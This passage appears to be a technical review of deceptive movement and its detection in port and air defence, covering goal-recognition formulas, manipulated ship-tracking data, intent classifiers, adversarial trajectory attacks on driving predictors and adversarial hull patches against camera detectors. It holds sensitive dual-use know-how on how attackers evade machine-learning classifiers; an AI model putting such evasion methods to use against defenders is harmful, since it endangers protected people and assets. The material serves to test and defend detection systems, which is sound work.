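Travelling via the false goal lengthened the journey by 74%, while the best deceptive route added only 15%. Two simpler strategies produced routes about as short as the best one but were less reliable. The observer already rated the true goal most likely on 8% to 38% of their paths, depending on where the researchers checked. On 40% of honest shortest paths, the observer could not identify the true goal at the halfway mark. A system that treats a vessel as suspicious because its destination is unclear will therefore raise many false alarms.

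Masters and Sardina point out that a person who sees a mover reach the false goal and carry on knows at once that it was not the real goal, whereas software that uses only the mover's present position keeps misjudging the goal for some distance beyond that point.

### How close a mover can come before the observer recognises its goal

Around each goal there is a distance within which this observer always ranks that goal first, whatever route the mover took. Masters and Sardina call it the radius of maximum probability. On the line between the true goal A and a false goal B there is a tipping point where the two excess costs are equal. If r is the distance from A to that point, then

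r − d(start, A) = [d(A, B) − r] − d(start, B)

and therefore

r = [d(A, B) + d(start, A) − d(start, B)] / 2

With several false goals, the smallest r applies. Given the distances in the example, A and B are about 8.4 units apart in open water, so the radius around A is about 4.2. The shortest route that keeps A from ranking as the most likely goal until the vessel reaches that radius is 13.3 units long, a third longer than the direct route.

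A defender can use the formula without knowing anything about the attacker's route. If two berths are 400 metres apart and equally far from the harbour mouth, the radius is 200 metres, which a boat moving at 15 metres per second covers in about 13 seconds. Goal recognition can establish early that the boat is heading for the berths, but not which one, so a designer who wants warning should treat neighbouring berths as a single goal.

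When a harmless destination lies directly beyond the asset, d(start, B) equals d(start, A) + d(A, B), and the radius is zero. The shortest routes to both are the same until the mover reaches the asset. A warship anchored beside a busy lane is in roughly this position, so inferring destinations doesn't protect it from a boat that follows the lane. It has to rely on distance and closing rate instead. The same is true against an attacker whose missile range exceeds the radius, since the attacker can fire before the observer ranks the asset first.

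### Wasteful routes and misplaced confidence

If the mover in the example had circled for 20 units before reaching the same point, the excess would be 22 units for A and 20 for B. The observer would still give A 12% and B 88%, although a watch officer would have become suspicious long before the mover reached that point.

*Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, a later paper by Masters and Sardina (2019), found that two leading methods handled such behaviour badly. In one simulation, a mover set off efficiently for one of three goals and then looped back repeatedly to the same spot. A method by Miquel Ramírez and Héctor Geffner gave the leading goal a probability of 96.9% at first, and a single pointless loop raised this to 98.4%. The other method, by Mor Vered and colleagues, compares path costs by their ratio. When the mover circled its starting point, this method came to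 rate the most distant goal as the most likely, although the mover had made no progress towards any goal.

Their remedy is to lower b as the path becomes less efficient. This keeps the goals in the same order but moves their probabilities closer together. Suppose b is the shortest distance to the best-fitting goal divided by the full length of the journey to that goal, including both the observed and implied parts. For the direct path in the example, b is 10/10 = 1, and A keeps its 12%. After 20 units of circling, b falls to 10/30, and A rises to 34%. Masters and Sardina suggest that the software could also report possible deception when its confidence falls below a set level.

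This check detects only paths that are wasteful for every goal. A mover that heads efficiently for a false goal does not trigger it until it turns away. The check should therefore push a careful deceiver from ambiguous routes that need little extra travel to routes that follow a false goal for longer and need more. This helps the defender but doesn't stop the deception. The check's weakness is that it also flags honest craft that never travel efficiently, such as a trawler that loops around a fishing ground all day.

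### An observer who learns

Masters and Sardina's original observer does not expect to be deceived, which they consider reasonable for a first encounter but not for an observer who sees the same mover repeatedly. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested repeated encounters in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, using grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 cells with five possible goals. Their observer was a small neural network, first trained on honest shortest paths, that then faced a deceptive mover 400 times. Each time, it predicted the goal from roughly the first half of the path, then learned from the full path and the true goal. The mover received the network's probabilities and could adjust too. The researchers ran the whole series 100 times.

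Movers with a fixed method did well at first and then steadily worse. One of these methods, from *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021), chooses ambiguous paths on the assumption that the observer's reasoning is known and does not change. Because its paths kept much the same shape, the network soon learned to associate their opening moves with the true goal. A mover that revised its behaviour after each encounter also did worse over time, since each revision was based on a version of the observer that had already changed. Cao and colleagues propose a method that adds a second, slower adjustment based on several encounters together. It kept the probability the network assigned to the true goal lowest throughout, but its paths were slightly longer.

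They attribute this success to anticipating how the observer will learn, but the experiments don't settle whether that is the cause. The mathematical argument relies on second-order terms, but the program uses an approximation that omits such terms to save computation. The new method's paths also became much more varied over the 400 encounters, and variety alone might explain why the network had trouble. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the two adapting movers began as copies of a deceptive planner or as honest ones, which matters for judging how much they learned.

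Both sides in this experiment know more than their counterparts at sea would. The attacker sees the defender's probabilities after every approach, whereas a real attacker would see at most whether a guard boat moved. The defender learns the true goal every time, but a port rarely finds out what a boat that turned away had intended. Berth records and AIS show where ordinary traffic went, which helps in estimating how real vessels behave but provides few examples of deception. The finding most likely to hold outside the experiment is that a deceptive pattern becomes less effective with repetition, provided that somebody records the outcomes and retrains the system.

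### An observer who acts on its estimate

In most studies of deceptive paths, the observer only watches. A defender also acts on the estimate, so a deceiver has to shift it far enough to change the defender's decision. Suppose one guard boat can cover either A or B, and an attack on A would do ten times as much harm as an attack on B. With the probabilities from the example, the expected harm is 0.12 × 10 = 1.2 at A and 0.88 × 1 = 0.88 at B. The guard boat should still go to A, even though the observer thinks B is far more likely. To change that decision, the mover would have to bring A's probability below 1 in 11, which requires a longer detour.

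Cao and colleagues let the observer act in a simpler way. They added pirates, simulated pursuers that moved as fast as the mover and always headed for the goal the network ranked first. They saved movers and networks after 50, 200 and 400 encounters and ran 100 trials for each combination. As the network gained experience, the pirates caught every kind of mover more often, though the capture rate rose most slowly for the mover with the new method. Always following the top-ranked goal is a poor rule for a defender because it ignores how much harm each mistake would do.

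A defender can also change the setting in advance so that movers reveal their goals sooner. Researchers on goal recognition design do this by rearranging a map to shorten the greatest distance that anyone can travel without revealing the goal. A port does something similar when it marks separate channels for the naval berths and the fishing quay. Masters and Sardina warn that such changes can also help a deceiver, because a mover in a well-separated layout can fake a goal convincingly from an earlier point. Separate channels therefore help most when crossing between them takes long enough for guards to respond.

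### Weighing one report at a time

A defender receiving a stream of sensor reports has to decide when there are enough of them. In sequential hypothesis testing, the observer computes a likelihood ratio for each report and multiplies it into a running product. The test ends when the product passes an upper limit, in favour of one hypothesis, or a lower limit, in favour of the other. If each report is twice as probable from a hostile craft as from a harmless one, five independent reports give a product of 32. A deceiver tries to produce reports that keep the product low, and can do so for as long as it can behave like a harmless craft and still achieve its goal.

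In *Adversarial Decision-Making in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Ralston and colleagues (2025) modeled a deceiver that moves along a single line and tries to stay close to a planned velocity with little effort. Its planning also includes an observer who tests whether the movement contains no misdirection or follows a particular misleading pattern, and the deceiver tries to make that pattern more credible. The researchers varied how much weight the deceiver gave to misdirection and simulated 10,000 paths.

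| Weight on misdirection | Cost of the deceiver's own task | Average log of the likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33 | −97.0 |
| low | 0.44 | −87.3 |
| medium | 0.78 | −78.1 |
| high | 1.32 | −69.6 |

At the highest weight, the task cost was four times its value without misdirection. Each increase in weight shifted the evidence by a similar amount, between 8.6 and 9.7, but added more to the task cost than the last (0.11, 0.34 and then 0.54). Even at the highest weight, the logarithm stayed far below zero, so on average the test would still have rejected the misleading pattern.

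In the second part of the study, the observer has agents who learn which misleading pattern the deceiver plans to use and can replace it with a weaker one. If the substitute is too weak, the deceiver becomes suspicious, so the observer has to limit how much it weakens the pattern. In one experiment, the average log ratio was 23.2 with the original pattern. Substitution lowered it to between 0.04 and 5.0, and the reduction was smallest where the penalty for arousing suspicion was highest. In another experiment, the interaction was repeated, and after two rounds the deceiver's costs and the test result were close to what they would have been without interference.

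Those results depend on the leak, and few ports have an agent among their attackers. They also depend on the deceiver accepting the altered pattern every time, which Zhou and colleagues say may not happen in practice. The increasing effort that misdirection requires doesn't depend on the leak, but the exact figures come from a one-dimensional model with linear equations and can't be used to estimate the effort for a real boat.

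### A cue is worth what it costs to fake

All these studies put a price on deception, and the price tells a designer how far to trust a cue. Let L be the likelihood ratio of a reassuring cue when no attacker imitates it, and let q be the share of attackers who do. If the imitators display the cue as often as harmless craft do, the ratio becomes

L′ = q + (1 − q) × L

Suppose 80% of harmless boats keep to the channel for the fishing quay, while only 10% of attackers would do so by chance. Then L is 0.125, and seeing a boat keep to the channel divides the odds that it is hostile by eight. If half the attackers imitate the fishing boats and keep to the channel just as often, L′ is 0.56, and the same behaviour cuts the odds by slightly less than half. If all the attackers do this, L′ is 1 and the behaviour doesn't change the odds.

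No designer knows q, but a designer can get some idea of it from how hard the behaviour is to imitate. Economists who study signalling argue similarly that a signal is credible when it is too hard to fake. An attacker can point the bow away from the asset with almost no effort and turn back within seconds, so a designer should assume that every competent attacker will do it when it helps. A longer route takes more fuel and time, but the 15% increase that Masters and Sardina measured would deter few people who have already decided to attack a warship, and it would deter them even less if the boat has no crew. The extra fuel and time matter mainly when there is a physical limit on them, such as an empty tank, nightfall or the arrival of a patrol.

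Staying away is the hardest cue to fake. An attacker who needs to touch the ship must eventually approach it or give up the attack, while a harmless crew can usually keep its distance easily. This difference makes the cue informative. A defender can create cues of this kind, for example by ordering boats to stop well short of the berth. If a rule is also hard for honest crews to follow, such as one requiring a long detour around a fishing ground, they will break it too, and the defender can't infer anything about intent from violations.

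The final approach remains a useful warning sign, even though careless speedboats also close in fast. An attacker can't avoid making this approach, and slowing down to look harmless gives the guards more time.

### From grids to open water and air

The grid experiments assume a short list of goals that always includes the true one. At sea, the list may omit it. If a warship anchored in the bay last night and nobody added it to the list, the software divides all the probability among the listed places and may give one of them 99%. Adding an "elsewhere" entry with a modest fixed likelihood partly fixes this, because the entry gains probability when the path fits none of the listed goals. It can't help if the path to the warship also fits a listed goal well.

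Goals at sea also move. The radius around an asset depends on the asset's position, so a ship under way has to recompute it continually. A turn by the ship can make a harmless vessel's course look threatening, or the reverse. According to *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026), methods that compute a deceptive path by optimisation have mostly assumed a single mover in an unchanging environment, which leaves out moving targets and teams that deceive together.

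The assumption of efficient travel fits some traffic much better than other traffic. A container ship on passage or an airliner on an airway takes close to the most efficient route, once the software accounts for currents, wind, traffic rules and shallow water. Fishing boats, pleasure craft, patrol vessels and aircraft on training flights often have no destination. A single value of b for all traffic will be too high for this second group. A designer could fit b separately for each type of vessel, but the type often comes from AIS or appearance, and an adversary can fake both.

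A ship needs room to turn and an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, whereas a mover on a grid can reverse direction in one step. These physical limits apply to attackers as well as honest traffic, so software that accounted for them properly could rule out some deceptions as impossible, but the calculation is slow. *Real-time goal recognition using approximations in Euclidean space* (2023) reports that evaluating a single observation against a single goal takes many minutes when the software plans with the mover's full dynamics. The boat described earlier, 3,000 metres from a berth, could arrive in 200 seconds. The paper therefore proposes estimates based on straight-line distance, which need no planning while the mover is under way. They are faster because they omit the dynamics that would have ruled out impossible routes.

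The radius carries over to real ports better than the percentages do. Masters and Sardina extended their framework from grids to continuous space in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (2019), and the formula uses only the distances between the entry point, the asset and the other possible goals. An evaluator can compute the radius from a port's charts for each asset and each entry point, then divide it by the top speed of a craft of the relevant size. If the resulting time is shorter than the guards need, inferring the destination can't serve as the main defence, however well the software performs on recorded traffic.

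## Testing a track classifier against altered behaviour

Developers usually test a track classifier on tracks that they kept out of training, and report the share it gets right. That share is an average over the behaviours in the test data, weighted by how common each one is there. An adversary can ignore the weights. Suppose a developer tests a classifier on three ways of attacking, with these invented results:

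| Behaviour | Share of the test attacks | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 99% |
| B | 28% | 98% |
| C | 2% | 10% |

Overall, the classifier detects 0.70 × 0.99 + 0.28 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.10 ≈ 97% of attacks. If attackers discover that C works and all switch to it, detection falls to 10% with the same software. The 97% also doesn't measure detection of behaviours missing from the test data. To learn how well a classifier works against deception, a tester has to alter the attackers' behaviour and measure how far detection falls.

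### The Naval Postgraduate School study

In *Testing Effects of Potential Adversary Manipulations of Ship-Tracking Data* (2024), Rowe, Lipow and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School altered data about real ships and measured how well standard machine-learning methods could still identify each ship's type. They used public AIS data from US coastal waters for 1 to 7 December 2021, with 44.6 million records from 23,787 ships. They dropped the 71% of records in which a ship had barely moved since its last report, along with duplicates and impossible jumps, and assembled the rest into 15,590 tracks.

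The researchers reduced each track to ten summary features and gave the models these instead of the track itself. They used a linear fit to estimate how much each feature helped to predict the ship's type. The table shows the total weight for each group of features.

| Group | Features and weights | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Hull | length 1.16, ratio of width to length 0.89 | 43% |
| Movement | average speed 0.68, variation in speed 0.44, distance from the nearest port 0.29, number of straight segments 0.05, number of marked accelerations 0.04, share of the recording that the track covers 0.00 | 31% |
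| Registration and equipment | type of identification number 0.67, class of radio receiver 0.59 | 26% |

Movement thus carried less than a third of the weight. A ship's size and paperwork did most of the work of identifying it.

The team then altered the eight numerical features, meaning those in the first two groups. Random changes proved uninformative, so they moved each feature up and down in even steps and recorded every method's accuracy at each step. The methods included decision trees, Bayesian networks, logistic models, nearest-neighbour matching and random forest, in which many decision trees vote on the answer. (The paper's abstract counts eight methods and its text lists nine.)

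In most cases accuracy fell steadily as the change grew. The rare exceptions could be large. Some models lost most of their accuracy at one size of change and little at the next, and a few, especially the Bayesian ones, became more accurate than on unaltered data. Decision tables withstood most changes but lost nearly 90% of their accuracy at the extremes of one feature, the distance from the nearest port. Random forest's accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.7% at worst. Altering two features together rarely reduced accuracy more than altering one, and the second change sometimes cancelled the effect of the first. A tester therefore has to try many sizes of change, because a model that withstands a small one may not withstand a slightly larger one.

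Some of the odd results may come from the way the researchers made the changes. They used the formula

X′ = X + k(X − M)

where X is a ship's value for a feature, M is the highest value in the feature's range (a second version used the lowest), and k runs from −1 to 1. At k = −1 the formula gives X′ = M for every ship, so the feature no longer distinguishes one ship from another. At k = 1 it gives X′ = 2X − M, which keeps the ships in the same order and doubles the differences between them. Rowe and colleagues expected roughly equal effects in the two directions and were struck that one method, naïve Bayes, did about 70% worse at −1 than at 1. But erasing a feature and stretching it are different tests, and there is little reason to expect equal results.

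The random forest's result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers made their test data by altering the training data. A random forest can come close to memorising its training examples, and a ship with one altered feature still matches its own training record on the other nine. Elsewhere in the study, accuracy at naming ship types was 83.1%, or 93.9% once the researchers merged cargo ships with tankers, so the starting accuracy of 100% in this test probably reflects memorisation. Nearest-neighbour matching, which looks up similar examples, was also almost unaffected. Neither result shows how these methods would handle a vessel that was not in the training data.

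The study altered features one at a time or in pairs, while a real change of movement alters several at once. A boat that slows down lowers its average speed, changes the variation in its speed and may end up closer to port. Changing only the average can produce data for a voyage that no ship could make. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that an adversary would have to make consistent changes along the whole track to avoid suspicion. The hull features describe the ship rather than its movement. A crew can enter a false length into AIS, but a radar or camera would still measure the actual ship.

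The models also predicted type, not intent. If attackers used a real tug, the study would count "tug" as a correct answer. Nobody played an opponent who adapted to a model's earlier answers, and the steps were the same for every model.

Rowe and colleagues report no major vulnerabilities and conclude that changes large enough to fool every model would be obvious to anyone who inspected the data. By their own figures, even those changes hardly affected the random forest. Their conclusion is reasonable for falsified records, but a boat that actually moves like a trawler leaves no falsified record to inspect.

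*Enhancing Trust in Battle-Management Systems That Use Artificial Intelligence* (Rowe, 2023), a summary for the same project's Navy sponsor, suggests a defence in which several different models run on the same data and disagreement between them is treated as a sign of manipulation. Rowe argues that inputs that fool more than one model are very hard to find. There is some reason to doubt this, because Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), who study attacks on the software of self-driving cars, note that an attacker without access to a model can prepare an attack on a substitute and transfer it. The project's published results give each model's accuracy separately, but not the share of altered ships that disagreement would have exposed or how often the models disagree about unaltered ones. Checking for disagreement may well catch clumsy falsification, but it offers little against good mimicry,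 because all the models will agree that the track is harmless.

### Intent classifiers and scripted opponents

Other researchers have trained classifiers to recognise intent directly. These often score higher on accuracy than classifiers of ship type, but the hostile craft in their tests follow scripts.

Tella, Tiriveedhi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Neural Networks for Early Maritime Threat Detection*, simulated 300 tracks of a boat near a target vessel: 100 wandering at random, 100 following the target and 100 chasing it. They held out 15 of each kind for testing. Several neural networks reached 100% accuracy on complete tracks, and the best reached 87% with only the first twelfth of a track. An older method based on entropy, here a measure of how irregular a track is, reached 97% at best.

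A perfect score on so few test tracks doesn't rule out a substantial error rate. A classifier that missed 18% of chases would still get all 15 right about one time in twenty. The simulation also made the task easier than it would be at sea, because every track began at the same point and the target always moved east. When the researchers rotated the tracks by random angles, the two recurrent networks, which process a track one step at a time, dropped to around 70%, while a simpler network stayed above 90% on longer tracks. The recurrent networks had apparently relied on compass direction or starting position, neither of which is related to intent.

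The networks received only the suspect boat's positions, not the target's, so they could learn the shape of a chase but could not determine whether the boat was chasing anything. The only harmless behaviour was a random walk, so the test did not show how the networks would classify a ferry on a straight course. The follower sometimes wandered or zigzagged, which makes it look less purposeful, but it did so at random times and not in response to the classifier, so no test included an opponent who adapts.

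*Multinomial HMMs for Intent Recognition in Maritime Domains* (Carlson, Navalta and colleagues, 2019) used more realistic behaviours. In a simulator from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a boat tried to ram a ship, block its path or herd it, or passed by harmlessly. The software describes each moment by what is changing, for instance whether the boat is getting closer, speeding up or turning towards the ship. It has one hidden Markov model for each behaviour. In each model, the boat passes through stages that can't be observed directly, and each stage makes certain changes more likely. The software picks the behaviour whose model gives the latest stretch of observations the highest probability.

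With 276 training runs and 8 test runs per behaviour, accuracy averaged about 67%. Carlson and colleagues attribute some of the errors to the behaviours looking alike in their early stages. Herding was especially hard to recognise because its most common observations were also common in ramming. Early warning depends on these early stages, so an attacker benefits from some ambiguity even without trying to deceive.

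*Early Classification of Intent for Maritime Domains Using Multinomial Hidden Markov Models* (Carlson, Navalta and colleagues, 2021) explains more fully how the hostile boats work. The defended ship follows the international collision rules and may take evasive action. In response, a blocking boat manoeuvres back in front of the ship, and a ramming boat keeps correcting its course. These boats are better opponents than boats on fixed paths, and they produce more varied tracks. But they react to the ship, and would behave the same way if the classifier were switched off.

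Two members of that group, Monica and Mircea Nicolescu, have since worked on neural networks with other colleagues. Sayed, Hakim and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-aware Deep Learning for Maritime Intent Recognition*, add measurements such as the closest point of approach and how quickly the bearing to the other vessel changes. A project summary, *Intent Recognition for Maritime Autonomy* (2022), reports about 97% accuracy on seven behaviours from the opening part of each track. With 20-second windows, accuracy was 81% to 88% across several classes and about 90% when the task was to separate hostile from benign. The summary mentions adversarial observations as a difficulty but reports no test in which an opponent tried to evade the models.

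Research on aircraft also includes deception among the intentions to recognise. *A GRU-Based Method for Predicting Intention of Aerial Targets* (Teng, Song and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes seven intentions, including the feint, using labels based on experts' judgement. *Attention-Enhanced Contrastive BiLSTM for UAV Intention Recognition Under Information Uncertainty* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses six intentions for drones and defines a feint as simulating an attack to deceive the enemy. Its network recognised about 531 of 544 feints in the test data. This is surprising, because a good feint looks like an attack until the aircraft breaks off. If software can separate the two almost perfectly from short samples, the feints in the data must differ visibly from the attacks. The network has learned one style of feint, so an adversary who knows this can use another.

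Niu and colleagues also removed part of the data. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% with a fifth of it missing, to 73% with half missing and to 46% with 70% missing. A real opponent could choose which parts are missing by choosing when to be out of sight.

Methods that fill gaps in track data can help the opponent. In *Multi-Target Behavior and Intent Prediction Under Incomplete Perception*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) track ground vehicles. They list camouflage and deception among the difficulties, but they set out to solve missing data. Their software fills long gaps by finding past tracks that resemble the present one. If a vehicle uses a gap to do something unusual, the repaired track may show typical behaviour instead.

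| Study | Intentions | Highest accuracy reported | Opposition in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tella and colleagues | 3, boats | 100% | fixed scripts |
| Carlson and colleagues, 2019 | 4, boats | about 67% | simulated boats, no adaptation to the classifier |
| *Intent Recognition for Maritime Autonomy* | 7, vessels | about 97% | no adapting opponent reported |
| Teng and colleagues | 7, aircraft | 89.7%, one step ahead | labelled examples, no adapting opponent reported |
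| Niu and colleagues | 6, drones | 98.25% | labelled examples, some with data missing |
| Bhutia and colleagues, 2026 | 3, aircraft | 93% | simulated flights with random noise |

The percentages can't be used to rank the methods. Bhutia and colleagues point out that research on air-target intention has no shared public dataset, and that each group chooses its own features, behaviours and labels. A group that picks easily distinguished intentions will report a higher figure.

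### What a vehicle can physically do

A tester who wants to alter tracks could simply edit the recorded positions until the classifier gives the wrong answer. This usually produces movements that no vehicle could make. If a track has one position every Δt seconds, moving a single position sideways by a distance d changes the implied acceleration at that point by

2d / Δt²

Shifting one position by 5 metres adds 10 metres per second squared to the calculated acceleration if positions are recorded every second, which is about the acceleration due to gravity. If they are recorded every ten seconds, the shift adds only 0.1, which many boats could manage. A check for impossible movement is therefore much stronger on frequent radar reports than on sparse AIS messages. Measurement errors cause similar jumps, so the tester has to smooth the recorded track before judging whether an altered one is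 possible.

Self-driving cars use software to predict where nearby vehicles will go over the next few seconds. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) was the first study of deliberate attacks on such predictions. The researchers tried to keep their altered tracks realistic by limiting speed, acceleration and changes in acceleration to ranges found in recorded traffic. They reduced the prediction error under attack by 28% by smoothing the observed tracks and training on altered examples.

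Schumann and colleagues compared that method with others on 1,024 left turns that 16 people had driven in a simulator. The attacking car turns across the path of a self-driving car, which has to predict the turn. Instead of editing positions, they altered what the driver controls: the acceleration and the curvature of the path, which is 1 divided by the turning radius. The altered controls determine each new state of the car:

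speed(t+1) = speed(t) + acceleration(t) × Δt

heading(t+1) = heading(t) + speed(t) × curvature(t) × Δt

The car then moves along its new heading at its new speed. The program first works backwards from a recorded track to the controls that would have produced it. It changes those controls slightly, within set limits, rebuilds the track from the equations and passes it to the predictor. It then calculates which further changes would increase the predictor's error, and repeats the process 100 times.

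A valid test has to keep the attacker's original manoeuvre possible after the approach is altered. Suppose the attacker's car is meant to turn left but is predicted to go straight on. If the altered approach leaves the car unable to turn, it will go straight on and the prediction will be right. Many earlier tests had no such condition on the rest of the journey and altered only the part of the track already given to the predictor.

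These are the results when the program tried to make the average prediction error as large as possible:

| What the tester altered | Average prediction error | Average acceleration the track required |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.12 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| positions | 4.05 m | 53.4 m/s² |
| positions, with limits taken from the data | 3.07 m | 49.4 m/s² |
| controls | 1.03 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| controls, keeping to the original manoeuvre | 0.25 m | 0.9 m/s² |

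Editing positions added 3.93 metres of error, but only 0.13 metres (about 3%) remained once the car had to obey physics and complete its turn. The tracks in the second and third rows required average accelerations of about five times gravity and turning radii of about 5 centimetres. A test built on them would count errors against a predictor that no driver could cause, and would make a simple acceleration filter look like an excellent defence. The 28% improvement that Zhang and colleagues measured may partly come from defending against such impossible tracks, though their limits might have worked better on other data. Schumann and colleagues think the limits failed here because they were based on the most extreme values in the simulator data, which included crashes with violent movements.

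A realistic attack can be dangerous even when it has little effect on the average error. In another experiment, the program searched for tracks that led to a collision while barely changing the predictor's output. More than 70% of the altered tracks led to collisions that the predictor did not predict. The average error was between 0.11 and 0.12 metres, as low as on unaltered tracks, so a tester who checked only that average would have found nothing wrong. For a port, the equivalent measures are how often an attacker gets close enough to do harm before the system flags it, and how much warning time remains when it is flagged.

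The attacking program had full access to the predictor, and each prediction covered only 1.2 seconds, so the percentages don't apply to ships. The method can still be used for ships, but it needs different equations because a boat slows down in a turn, slides sideways and drifts with wind and current. Its bow may therefore not point in the direction it is moving.

### A test procedure

These studies suggest a five-part procedure for a classifier that uses only track data. Such a classifier can't check its inferences about movement against camera images. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) evaluates that check for disguised uncrewed vessels. Classifiers of swarm tactics need the same precautions, applied to several tracks at once.

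1. **Fix the threat model before the test.** The tester counts an attack as successful if the attacker reaches the asset or weapon range before a useful warning. The tester also fixes the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic and keeps it the same for every classifier and every round. Otherwise a classifier could score well by flagging everyone.

2. **Alter movement and not features.** The tester changes the throttle and rudder of a simulated boat, runs the result through simulated sensors and the real tracking software, and lets the system compute its own features. Speed, acceleration and distance from port then change together, as they would at sea. False AIS entries belong in a separate test, unless the threat model allows the attacker to combine them with movement.

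3. **Respect the vehicle's limits.** These limits should come from the performance of real craft, including the fastest that an attacker could plausibly obtain, and not from the most extreme value in a dataset. Every altered track must also still reach the asset. An experienced boat handler can try to steer a few of the tracks on the water, which shows whether the simulator is too generous or too strict.

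4. **Let the opponent adapt.** A search program plays the attacker. It tries an approach, receives only the feedback that the threat model allows, changes its behaviour and tries again. The tester reports how detection and warning time decline as the number of attempts grows, and how much extra time or distance the successful approaches cost. The developers can then retrain the classifier on those approaches, after which the tester must start a new search, because the old approaches show only whether the software has learned them.

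A failed search is weak evidence of safety, since the search program may be poor. Schumann and colleagues used a method that needs a model whose output changes smoothly with its input. A random forest's output changes in jumps, so the method can't be applied to it directly, and a tester might mistake that limitation for robustness. Other methods need only the model's outputs, but Schumann and colleagues describe them as sometimes slow and unreliable. A tester can check a search program by running it first on a classifier with a known weakness. If it doesn't find that weakness, its failure to find one in the real system is little evidence of safety. The tester should share the tracks that deceived the classifier only with the people who repair the system, but publish the detection rates and costs.

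5. **Hold out whole behaviours.** A tester who cuts tracks into overlapping windows and then divides them at random puts near-copies in both the training and the test data. In the aircraft study by Teng and colleagues, neighbouring samples share 11 of their 12 moments, so the division has to come before the cutting. Keeping whole tracks apart removes the copies, but it still tests only familiar behaviour. A stricter tester removes every ramming attack from the training data, for example, trains the classifier on blocking and herding, and counts how many ramming boats it flags as hostile under any label. Repeating this for each behaviour gives a rough idea of how the classifier would handle an attack that nobody thought to simulate. The tester should withhold some harmless behaviours too, such as pilot boats coming alongside, because otherwise a classifier that flags everything unfamiliar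 would pass.

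## Checking appearance against motion

The dummies aboard the boat that struck Tutor changed how it looked but not how it moved. A defender with both a camera and a radar can look for a mismatch between appearance and motion, because a visual disguise does not change the speed and course that radar measures. How much this helps depends on what the software compares.

### Presence checks and consistency checks

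A presence check tries to match each radar track to a camera detection and raises an alarm if a track has no match. It catches ordinary faults, such as a lens covered in spray, and any attack that hides a boat from the camera, since the boat still reflects radar. It raises no alarm if the camera detects a boat but mislabels it as a fishing boat, because the radar track still has a match.

A consistency check also uses the label to look up the normal range of movement for the reported class, and it raises an alarm if the radar track falls outside that range.

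| Camera reports | Radar measures | Presence check | Consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | a track | alarm | cannot run |
| a fishing boat | movement normal for a fishing boat | no alarm | no alarm |
| a fishing boat | movement unusual for a fishing boat | no alarm | alarm |

An attacker can still evade both checks, but only by really moving like a fishing boat for as long as the checks run.

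Both checks need software that matches each track to the right detection, which is hard in a crowded harbour. If two boats cross in front of the camera, the software may give a yacht's label to a ferry and raise a false alarm. It may also give a ferry's label to an attacker and treat the attacker's speed as normal.

The label and the track must also come from sources that the adversary can't alter together. Models of normal traffic that account for vessel type usually take both the type and the track from AIS, so a crew that falsifies its AIS messages controls both sides of the comparison.

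### Class and motion from the same camera

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, a consistency check for self-driving cars. The paper's attacker displays a pattern on the back of a car so that the self-driving car behind mistakes it for a person and brakes. Tracking software draws a box around each object in every video frame. PercepGuard passes the positions and sizes of these boxes to a recurrent network, which has learned to classify objects as cars, people, bicycles, buses or trucks by how their boxes change over time. If the network's classification differs from the label the car's software gave the object, PercepGuard raises an alarm. It needs only five frames, about a sixth of a second of video.

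On recorded driving video, PercepGuard raised false alarms on 5% of harmless objects and detected more than 99% of attacks by adversaries who didn't know about it. Adversaries who did know designed patterns that changed the label and also distorted the boxes, for instance by making a car's box tall and narrow. Detection then fell to 86% in the worst case. When the attacker could alter most of the scene and not just a patch on the car, it fell to 42%. (The paper gives 62.7% as the share of those attacks that succeeded, but its own formula yields about 51%.)

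PercepGuard is vulnerable to this because the label and the boxes come from the same images. Man and colleagues therefore used other sensors to add the speed of the car carrying the camera and its speed relative to the object. They tested the extended version in a simulator against adversaries who knew how it worked.

| Sensors the attacker controls | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| camera | 99% |
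| camera and lidar | 98% |
| camera and speed sensor | 85% |
| all three | 73% |

The 86% and 99% figures aren't directly comparable, because the first comes from real video and the second from the simulator. Within the simulator, though, detection depended on whether the attacker had left at least one informative sensor untouched. The speed sensor mattered more than lidar, because the network could partly recover lidar's information from the changing size of the boxes.

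In trials with real vehicles in a parking garage and on a campus street, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. Both misses happened when the two vehicles moved no faster than a person walks, so their true motion matched the false label. Other teams have had less success with PercepGuard. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) reports an F1 score of 0.781 on 147 altered sequences. F1 combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. *FlyTrap* (2025) tested PercepGuard on drones that follow a target by camera and found that it flagged only 2.8% of attacks, which is lower than its original false-alarm rate on harmless objects.

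Some of PercepGuard's developers have since tried a different kind of evidence. *VOGUES*, by Muller, Man and colleagues, describes a system that estimates an object's component parts and compares them with its label. This may expose a car with a misleading pattern on its back, but a converted fishing skiff still has the parts of a fishing skiff. *PhySense*, by Yu, Li and colleagues, describes another defence, which combines several kinds of reasoning to detect wrong labels. To detect a real vessel in disguise, the defender needs evidence that doesn't depend on its hull.

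### Printed patterns on a hull

Jon Reifschneider of Duke University adapted PercepGuard's idea to ports by taking the class from a shore camera and the motion from radar. *When appearance and motion disagree* first tests the camera alone, to see whether an attacker could change a boat's label with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to mislead image software.

Reifschneider trained three detectors on 25,262 images of vessels, 261 of which showed uncrewed attack craft. Without patches, the detectors found 91% to 96% of the attack craft in the shore-camera test images and classified 84% to 96% correctly. An optimisation program then designed patches in printable colours for the lower hull. It simulated glare, spray, blur, rough water and changes in distance and angle so that the patches would work in varied conditions. Each patch was meant either to hide the craft or to make the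 detector label it as a fishing or recreational boat.

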